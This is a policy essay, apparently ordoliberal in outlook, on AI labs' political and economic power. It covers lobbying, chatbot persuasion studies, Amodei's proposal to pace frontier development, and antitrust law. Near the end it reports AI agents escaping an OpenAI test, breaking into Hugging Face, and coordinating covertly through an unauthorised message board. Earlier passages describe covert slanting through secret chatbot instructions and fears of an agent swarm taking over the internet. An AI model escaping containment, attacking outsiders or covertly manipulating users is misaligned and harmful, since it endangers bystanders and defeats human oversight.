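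The industry also gains much of its influence through contact with officials. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent 5.8 million dollars on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while Anthropic spent 1.01 million and OpenAI 920,000, both records for the labs. Nvidia spent 1.9 million, up from 80,000 a year earlier. The newsletter also reports that Trump cited a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among his reasons for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. Huang's influence on a matter that had little to do with chips probably came from his company's importance to the economy rather than from campaign donations or lobbying.

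A rich investor in a competitive industry can fund a political campaign without having private power in Böhm's sense. Concentration matters because it makes political action easier to organise, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and a campaign to stop it would cost 10. If two equal firms share the industry, each would save 50, so either would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. With 20 equal firms, each would save only 5, so none would pay for it alone. AI fits the two-firm case fairly well. Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Anthropic together gave 115 million dollars.

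An ordoliberal would not be much reassured that the pro-safety side spent more on the candidates. Eucken wanted the state to limit organised interests whatever their aims, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which safety rules Congress adopts. Voters heard from two well-funded camps, but both got much of their money from the industry Congress was considering regulating. However, the two camps worked against each other, which the German coal owners and their customers could not have done. This makes the industry easier to regulate than if it were united.

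Campaign Legal Center proposes better disclosure, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates and, eventually, overturning the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. That framework rests on the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, so only the Court or a constitutional amendment can change it. Better disclosure would be easier to achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, Leading the Future moved more than 30 million dollars through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. A duty to name the original donor would apply equally to every industry and would not require officials to judge anyone's politics.

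### A theory of harm for chatbots

Before a competition authority can act, it needs a theory of harm, which explains how a company's conduct does damage. Most of these theories concern higher prices, worse products or less innovation. In January 2025 the competition lawyer Viktoria Robertson, whom cep quotes, called for theories that also cover damage to democracy, both in merger cases and in cases against single dominant firms. She thinks they would help authorities examine cases where powerful companies "enter the political terrain without any democratic legitimisation".

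Küsters tried to supply one that July in *The Algorithmic Hand*, written for cep. His argument has four steps, and the first is economic. A lab with many users learns from their questions and improves its model, the better model attracts more users, and newcomers cannot catch up. The lab can then profit from its position. A leaked OpenAI presentation offered partner publishers "priority placement" in ChatGPT's answers, though the offer did not include paid rankings at that time.

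In the second step, the company that controls the answers begins to shape what people want and believe. Küsters writes that a slant can enter through the training data, the filters the company puts between model and user, or the wording of the answer. Filters are the easiest to observe. When users ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on their own computers and asked whether Taiwan was a nation state, it gave a nuanced answer. In DeepSeek's app, the same model was vaguer, and through the search service Perplexity, its answer was so evasive that it had no political content.

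The third step in the argument is that the usual measures don't capture this kind of power. A company's share of advertising or cloud sales is a poor measure of its influence on beliefs, and a free chatbot has no price to raise. Küsters cites the General Court's remark on plurality in *Google Android* as a sign that judges can look beyond these measures. He wants new measures of a company's ability to set the public agenda.

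Finally, the company's choices about its model become a private constitution. The rules on what a chatbot will discuss, and in what tone, apply to every user, and no parliament has voted on them. Küsters connects this with Großmann-Doerth's fear of a "self-created law" of business. Makris and Lubinski, who also argue from the ordoliberal tradition, give an example from social media. In early 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts by default, which made candidates harder to find for people who had not asked for the change.

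The first step is the weakest. Several labs have stayed close to the frontier, and Küsters concedes that models seem to be becoming a commodity, so that ordinary competition law may work better than he had thought. The fourth step depends on the first, because a private rule binds people only if they have nowhere else to go. The second step is independent of the first, since a company could in principle sway its own users even in a competitive market. Experiments can also test its claim about human behaviour.

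### How persuasive a chatbot can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic.

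The best-performing human persuaders could win 1,000 pounds. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For a second experiment, 43 of these debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
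| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment. They outperformed human debaters mostly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

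These results leave little doubt that chatbots can persuade people, at least in text. The persuasive systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so no single company has a monopoly on this ability. But the participants had agreed to discuss a political topic with someone arguing for one side. A company that wanted to influence its users would first have to get them into such a conversation.

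### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that agreement. They built a chatbot service with most of ChatGPT's features and recruited registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

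The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month. The 1-point shift is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The topic seldom came up, which explains part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and economic news to the service, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Passing remarks are also a poor way to change someone's mind. Even if the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who saw a mention, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

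The study is the best evidence so far on companies secretly pushing their own opinions, and it suggests they would achieve little by doing so. Cruder attempts are easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users quickly noticed, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

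But a company doesn't have to wait for an opening if users ask about politics themselves. Velez and colleagues came close to testing this in a side experiment on another subject, social media. They paid participants to discuss it with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable picture and the others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert remarks. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101. Slanted answers to users' own questions may therefore be more dangerous than covert remarks, though a company would have to keep giving them because the effect fades.

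Neither study tested omission. A chatbot that leaves out a scandal, or is vague about it as DeepSeek's app is about Taiwan, makes no argument that a user could notice or that these experiments could measure. The studies also don't show what motives companies might have, because researchers gave the instructions in every case. Companies do sometimes use their products for politics. When New York's mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on Uber's cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that let passengers send objections to city officials. The city dropped the plan within days and adopted a cap only in 2018. But Uber did this openly and asked its customers for help with something they already cared about.

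Even a small effect might matter in a close election. If 40 per cent of voters use one company's chatbot and it moves 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.8 points, which is about the winning margin in Wisconsin in each of the last three presidential elections. But this assumes that the uncertain 1-point estimate is correct, and that people change their vote as easily as their opinion of basic income, a topic Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

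### Who should judge plurality

Critics of Robertson's and Küsters's approach object that competition authorities have neither the competence nor the mandate to protect democracy. The authorities' staff are lawyers and economists who know how to define markets and estimate costs. The EU's merger regulation leaves media plurality to national governments. Makris and Lubinski want competition law to protect democracy, but they warn against giving up real innovation for "speculative or weakly evidenced democratic gains".

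An ordoliberal has a further reason to hesitate, because an official who can decide whether a chatbot's answers are diverse enough also has power over opinion, and the next government will appoint that official's successor. Küsters does not want to replace "one private arbiter with a public censor". He proposes that an assembly of citizens chosen by lot decide which values a model should have. This would be more legitimate than a company's decision, but if every model followed the same assembly, it would reduce the variety of views he wants to protect.

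However, authorities don't always have to judge content. German broadcasting law presumes that a company with 30 per cent of the television audience has too much power over opinion, regardless of what it broadcasts. A similar limit for chatbots could be based on the share of people who get their news mainly from one company's assistant. Measuring that share would be difficult, but it wouldn't require judging the assistant's answers.

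The other main objection is that competition already limits the danger. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Claude, Gemini or a free Chinese model. If companies pushed in different directions, some of their influence would cancel out, and in the example above a chatbot used by 10 per cent of voters instead of 40 would move the margin by only 0.2 points. The objection is persuasive when applied to deliberate campaigns by one company, and it is the best reason to doubt that Küsters's theory describes the present market.

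The argument that competition will correct a chatbot's slant is less persuasive when users cannot see the slant. Someone who has never heard of a story that their chatbot omits has no reason to look for another chatbot. Competing models can also lean the same way. Küsters cites research in which the larger models reliably answered questions on US policy from the centre-left. He attributes part of such bias to training data drawn from the same internet, where English is by far the most common language.

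### Three remedies compared

The ordoliberal remedy would be to add providers and make switching easy. This would not require officials to review chatbots' answers, and it would protect against the worst case, in which one assistant becomes most people's main source of news. The order that reopened WhatsApp to rival chatbots serves this purpose, although the European Commission justified it on other grounds. But adding providers does little about biases they all share.

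A Dutch merger offers another model. In June 2025 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets let DPG Media, a large newspaper publisher, buy the broadcaster RTL Nederland on conditions meant to keep news diverse. Independent foundations received special shares and a veto over the choice of editors-in-chief at RTL's news service and DPG's news site NU.nl. The newsrooms had to stay separate, and the news sites had to stay free to read. The conditions divided power inside the company, so the authority did not have to judge any article.

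Küsters thinks the decision shows how an authority can protect plurality, but he also asks whether it had the expertise and whether firms can predict such conditions. Similar conditions on an AI lab might give an independent foundation a veto over changes to how the lab's chatbot handles political questions. Such a veto might not last. In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, and staff and investors brought him back. An authority can also impose these conditions only when it reviews a merger, and the leading labs mostly grew without buying competitors.

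Transparency duties apply even to companies that never merge. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content, gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. Neither law deals directly with a chatbot's slant on lawful topics. A stronger rule could require companies to publish their chatbots' standing instructions, as xAI began to do after the Grok affair, and to label any paid placement. Training can also produce a slant that does not appear in the instructions, so outside researchers would need the right to ask every leading chatbot the same questions each month and publish the differences.

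Warning users about bias may achieve less. In experiments with 2,582 people, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted the views of those who wrote with them, and telling them about the bias did not help. Transparency is more useful to journalists, competitors and researchers, who can expose a hidden slant and give users a reason to leave.

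## The 2026 proposal to let rival labs agree on a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on frontier labs to slow down together and asked the US government to relax competition law so that they could. Ordoliberals are especially distrustful of agreements between competitors to limit output. But Amodei thinks competition is making a disaster more likely. If he is right, a law against such agreements also blocks the most obvious way to reduce that risk.

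### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI capability gains, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and he fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He expects that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then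 were too weak to teach safety researchers much. Today's models would be more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under the proposal's first step, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access. The evaluators would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Under the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Under the third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, common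 tests before release, and a "speed limit" on models that can build their own successors.

The second step is the one that raises problems under competition law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), Amodei wants Washington either to mediate between the companies or to permit a narrow set of conversations between them. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is candid about why labs would join, but the same reason would concern a competition lawyer.

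### How rivals and the White House responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost immediately. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman soon added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety.

President Trump dismissed the idea, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also called the risks a hoax and himself a sufficient guardrail. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded more carefully. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so they could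 slow down whenever they liked. But he said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", because product liability and market pressure already disciplined them (The Next Web, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that companies further behind, including Mistral, the leading European lab, accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. A slowdown that binds every lab preserves the current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

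### Why competition can make labs less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal version of Amodei's worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and if it is unsafe, everyone loses everything.

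Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by d. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates to lose. If the leader takes precaution s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own precaution to just under s − d, which is then also what it can expect to gain. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as

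s − d ≤ s × (1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader can win the race only if its precaution is no greater than its lead divided by e, which measures how much the teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.2 and e at its maximum of 1, the leader takes precaution of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If the lead is also 0.5, the leader can be as careful as it likes.

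This result is uncomfortable for ordoliberals because the close rival that takes power away from a firm in Böhm's theory makes the leader reckless in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues. They found that adding teams can raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A pacing agreement should therefore let labs compare their safety measures without revealing how strong their next models are. Competition lawyers would want the same restriction for their own reasons.

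The model has a single finish line and no customers, while real labs sell products every day to businesses that can leave after a bad failure. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition official has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. That is plausible for failures that paying customers notice, but less plausible for harm to people who aren't customers and so can't switch to another lab.

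### A game between two labs

A simpler game shows what an agreement would have to do. Labs A and B each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets a payoff of 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 3, although both would get 6 if they were careful. Sacks's advice to slow down alone is harder to follow than it sounds, because a lab that takes it loses 2 and its rival gains 5.

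An agreement with a penalty solves the problem. Going fast always gains a lab 2, so a fine of more than 2 makes caution the better choice if every breach is detected. If only half are detected, the fine has to exceed 4, which is why Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

Labs that meet again and again might not need a fine. Suppose a lab that breaks the agreement gets 8 once and then 3 in every later round, because the other lab stops cooperating. If it counts each round as worth a fraction w of the one before, it will keep the agreement as long as

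6 ≥ 8 × (1 − w) + 3 × w

or w is at least 0.4. Patient labs can hold to a pact simply by watching each other. But a lab that expects the present round to settle the race for good doesn't care about later rounds. If AI soon improves itself as quickly as Amodei fears, an informal pact is likely to fail just when it matters most.

### The same agreement as a cartel

The table would also describe two sellers fixing prices if "careful" were relabeled "high price" and "fast" were relabeled "low price". The sellers prefer 6 to 3 and need a way to punish cheating, as the Saxon pulp makers did in the 1890s. The table counts only the labs' payoffs and leaves out customers and bystanders. The labs might get 6 instead of 3 because there are fewer accidents, or because they spend less on training and sell their old models for longer. It would probably be some of both.

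The agreement could also keep out a third firm. Suppose a newcomer would earn 5 in sales and spend 4, for a profit of 1. Labs A and B agree that nobody should release a model without a test that costs each lab 2, and the cloud companies that host the models adopt this rule. The newcomer would now lose 1, so it stays out, and A and B evenly split the customers it would have had. If serving them costs almost nothing, each lab gains 2.5 in sales and spends 2 on the test, so both profit from the agreement even if the test does not improve safety.

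A similar case involving diesel cars shows that rivals who meet to set a minimum standard can also limit everyone's effort. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The three companies had held technical meetings about cleaning exhaust gas with a liquid called AdBlue. Some of this cooperation was harmless, as the Commission acknowledged. But they had also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, and assured one another that none of them would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

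### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit the pace of AI progress fits this wording closely. A good purpose doesn't take an agreement outside the prohibition. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to pay some of them to close because the industry had too much capacity. The Court treated the plan as having the object of restricting competition, even though the government had backed it.

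The third paragraph of Article 101 lifts the prohibition if an agreement meets four conditions, which the companies have to prove.

| Condition in Article 101(3) | Argument for a pacing agreement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress | Safer models are better products | It slows one kind of progress to help another |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Users suffer fewer failures | Much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers |
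| Every restriction is indispensable | No lab can afford to slow down alone | Labs could run common tests without limiting pace, or ask for a law |
| Competition survives in a substantial part of the market | Labs would still compete on price and products | An effective agreement would have to include nearly all the leading labs |

Until a reform in May 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. In 1999 the Commission granted one to washing machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales, who had agreed to stop making the least efficient models. It weighed the savings in electricity and pollution against the loss of cheaper machines. Amodei wants something close to this kind of exemption from Washington. Since the reform, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, knowing that an authority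 or a court may later disagree. Constantin notes that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards among competitors covers sustainability.

That safe harbour would be a fair starting point for AI. The companies must let any interested competitor help set the standard, may not force outsiders to adopt it, and must leave members free to do more. They may exchange only the confidential information they need. Finally, either the standard must leave prices largely unaffected or the members must together have no more than 20 per cent of the market, a condition the leading labs might fail.

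Companies can still ask the Commission for informal guidance. Under a notice last revised in 2022, officials can answer new questions of law by letter, though a letter doesn't bind the courts. The Commission can act quickly. In April 2020, when hospitals were running short of medicines, it cleared a plan by generic drug makers to coordinate production. According to Constantin, no lab had asked the Commission to clear an agreement on a slower pace. An American waiver would not protect the labs from Article 101.

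### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that a pause could be condemned this way because it would look like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when not to bring products to market. Clearer terms would make the pause more likely to hold, but would also make it look more like a cartel.

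Safety is also an unreliable defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to quote prices before a client had chosen an engineer, on the grounds that cheap bids lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good for customers, and that a profession cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition is dangerous. Amodei is worried about harm on a far larger scale than a collapsed bridge, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on the scale of the harm.

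On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging an agreement to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Praise for a proposal is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the plaintiffs also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They are seeking three times their losses in damages, a risk that may discourage even harmless talks.

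Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), when OpenAI's charter already included a promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an antitrust case may deter labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even where the benefits are clear. One suggestion, also published in Lawfare, is a law like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Another is for the Justice Department and the FTC to state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

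Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them, and the most common answer was that existing law would be enough if the agencies gave prompt opinions on particular plans. One panellist recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued that regulation in advance was best, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes the view of Evan Miller, a lawyer who also thinks that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

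A waiver looked unlikely by the autumn. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not enacted one when the consumers sued. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called their request "moat-digging".

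The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A lab that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably ask for a law and, until there is one, for permission to agree with its rivals on a slower pace. Asking for both is suspicious only if the labs would be content with the permission and accept a delay in the law.

### The ordoliberal answer

In its October 2026 post, Think Ordo! accepts the argument that a lab in a race cannot rely on its competitors to slow down when it does, and that binding requirements for all labs remove the disadvantage of being careful. The post also identifies influence over the safety requirements for entering the market as a source of economic power that Eucken did not have to consider in this form. Whoever agrees on the conditions for further development also decides what competitors can do, even if safety is the real motive.

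Cooperation between labs should therefore have a narrow purpose, independent control and fair terms for other companies that want to join. Think Ordo! insists above all that the leading companies must not decide whether a newcomer's precautions are good enough. These conditions deal with most of the dangers in the examples above. A narrow purpose would have allowed the carmakers' harmless technical work but not their understanding not to exceed the legal standard. An independent body could refuse to adopt a test that does nothing for safety.

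Early ordoliberals would probably have wanted more than a waiver, which is a permit that officials give to a named group of companies. It resembles the cartel permits that the economics minister could grant under the German Act of 1957, and the Freiburg programme had no place for such permits. Eucken would have asked the legislature to limit the pace of every lab, including those that never wished to join an agreement. The game supports him, since the penalty of more than 2 that labs need works equally well whether they agree on it themselves or parliament imposes it. The choice matters a great deal to everyone else, because a parliament can also hear from customers, small competitors and people who use no AI.

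American anti-monopoly writers are harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they accept that safety talks need some structure until Washington offers better leadership. Their suspicion fits the incentives of a leading lab, but it doesn't address the problem that even a lab with honest motives does badly by slowing down alone. Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a lab invites can hardly risk angering it, and if they earn far less than the lab's own staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's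 books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

### Who pays for the tests

Safety rules can protect companies that are already large, even when nobody intends it. If a set of tests costs $10 million, a lab with 50 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a newcomer with 100,000 customers pays $100 per customer. Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

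The exemption for small companies answers the charge fairly well, but it weakens the protection. A small company can now train a capable model for a few million dollars, and that model can be as dangerous as a large lab's. A rule based on what a model can do would cover this danger, but small companies would again bear the cost of complying. One solution is for a public body to test every model above a given level of capability and recover the expense through a levy on the industry's revenue. At 0.1 per cent, a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars would pay 10 million, and one with revenue of 1 million would pay 1,000. Every lab would face the same test and the same rate, which is as close to order policy as a safety rule is likely to get.

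Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Suppose a law requires outside evaluators but lets each lab choose its own, with no licence required, and allows the government to block a model only by convincing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would do little to keep newcomers out, and unlicensed evaluators might even be cheaper for them. The public would bear the risk, because a lab could choose a lenient evaluator and the government could not block a model until the danger was imminent.

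A company can gain this kind of influence by writing the first draft of a law. Legislators may welcome the help because the company knows more about the technology than they do, and its competitors and critics may see the text late or not at all. Publishing every draft a company gives a legislator would be a simple remedy and would apply equally to all sides.

Amodei has moved closer to a public rule since his September essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and that the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends similar steps. He still rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might then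 build the technology first.

### A private pact now or a public rule later

The best argument for a private pact is that the public rule may come too late. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The events of 2026 support the comparison. The president called the danger a hoax, and even a Congress that wants a strong law needs his signature or enough votes to override his veto. Europe's record is better. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the riskiest general models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but those duties don't limit the pace of development.

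Whether the pact is worth having depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose it makes customers pay 5 per cent more for AI services worth 100 billion dollars a year, which costs them 5 billion. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a 300-billion-dollar accident from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, it saves 9 billion a year on average and is worth having. If it lowers the chance only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves 3 billion and is not. For an accident ten times as costly, it is worth having in both cases. The labs know most about the probabilities but also have the most to gain from a high estimate, so somebody else should check the calculations.

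The calculation also leaves out what happens afterwards. Private agreements that a government permits in an emergency tend to last, as the German cartels of the First World War did. Labs that meet every month to discuss the pace of development will begin to discuss other matters too. And a president who dislikes a competitor, or wants a particular model released, would need to pressure only one committee.

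The ordoliberal position gives a better answer than its rivals on what the labs should be free to agree on. Sharing incident reports and testing methods does little harm to competition and needs only clear guidance, which the American agencies and the Commission could issue now. A limit on pace decides who may compete and how, so it should come from a legislature and bind everyone. Sacks would rely on liability, which leaves the race as it is until after the first large accident. A broad waiver gives the companies a power that even well-meaning ones would be tempted to use against newcomers.

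The position is much weaker on timing, because it assumes a state willing to make the rule, and in late 2026 the United States was not. If evidence of an imminent danger appeared before a law did, forbidding the labs to agree would be a poor way to honour the principle. A competition authority could then clear a pact for a few months at a time, as the Commission did for the drug makers in 2020. It should publish the terms, admit any lab that asked to join, and appoint and pay the evaluators itself. Eucken would have disliked even this, but it would leave the labs no control over who may enter and give the legislature time to act.

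## The Hugging Face break-in and the liability principle

David Sacks told the labs that they could slow down without an antitrust waiver because product liability already disciplined them. Eucken also put great trust in liability. He thought that owners who have to answer for their losses enter new markets carefully and hesitate to buy companies whose debts they might have to pay. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some evidence of how far this holds for frontier AI.

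### The accident and the claims

OpenAI deliberately loosened its models' safeguards to test their cybersecurity skills. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target an outside company. The attack lasted about two and a half days. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

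OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access to its offices for six days in total. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

Competition could not have protected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any part of this test and could not refuse the risk. Liability has to give outsiders in this position the protection that customers get from being able to choose a rival supplier.

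Hugging Face bore the direct loss and had the clearest claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked for the full record of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of compute so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither. A victim is free not to sue, but liability then puts no pressure on the company that caused the harm.

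On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California. It argued that it had the right to sue under the state's unfair competition law because the incident had forced it to divert staff and money. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, which is almost exactly what Eucken's principle forbids. The group wants an injunction, not damages. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

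California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

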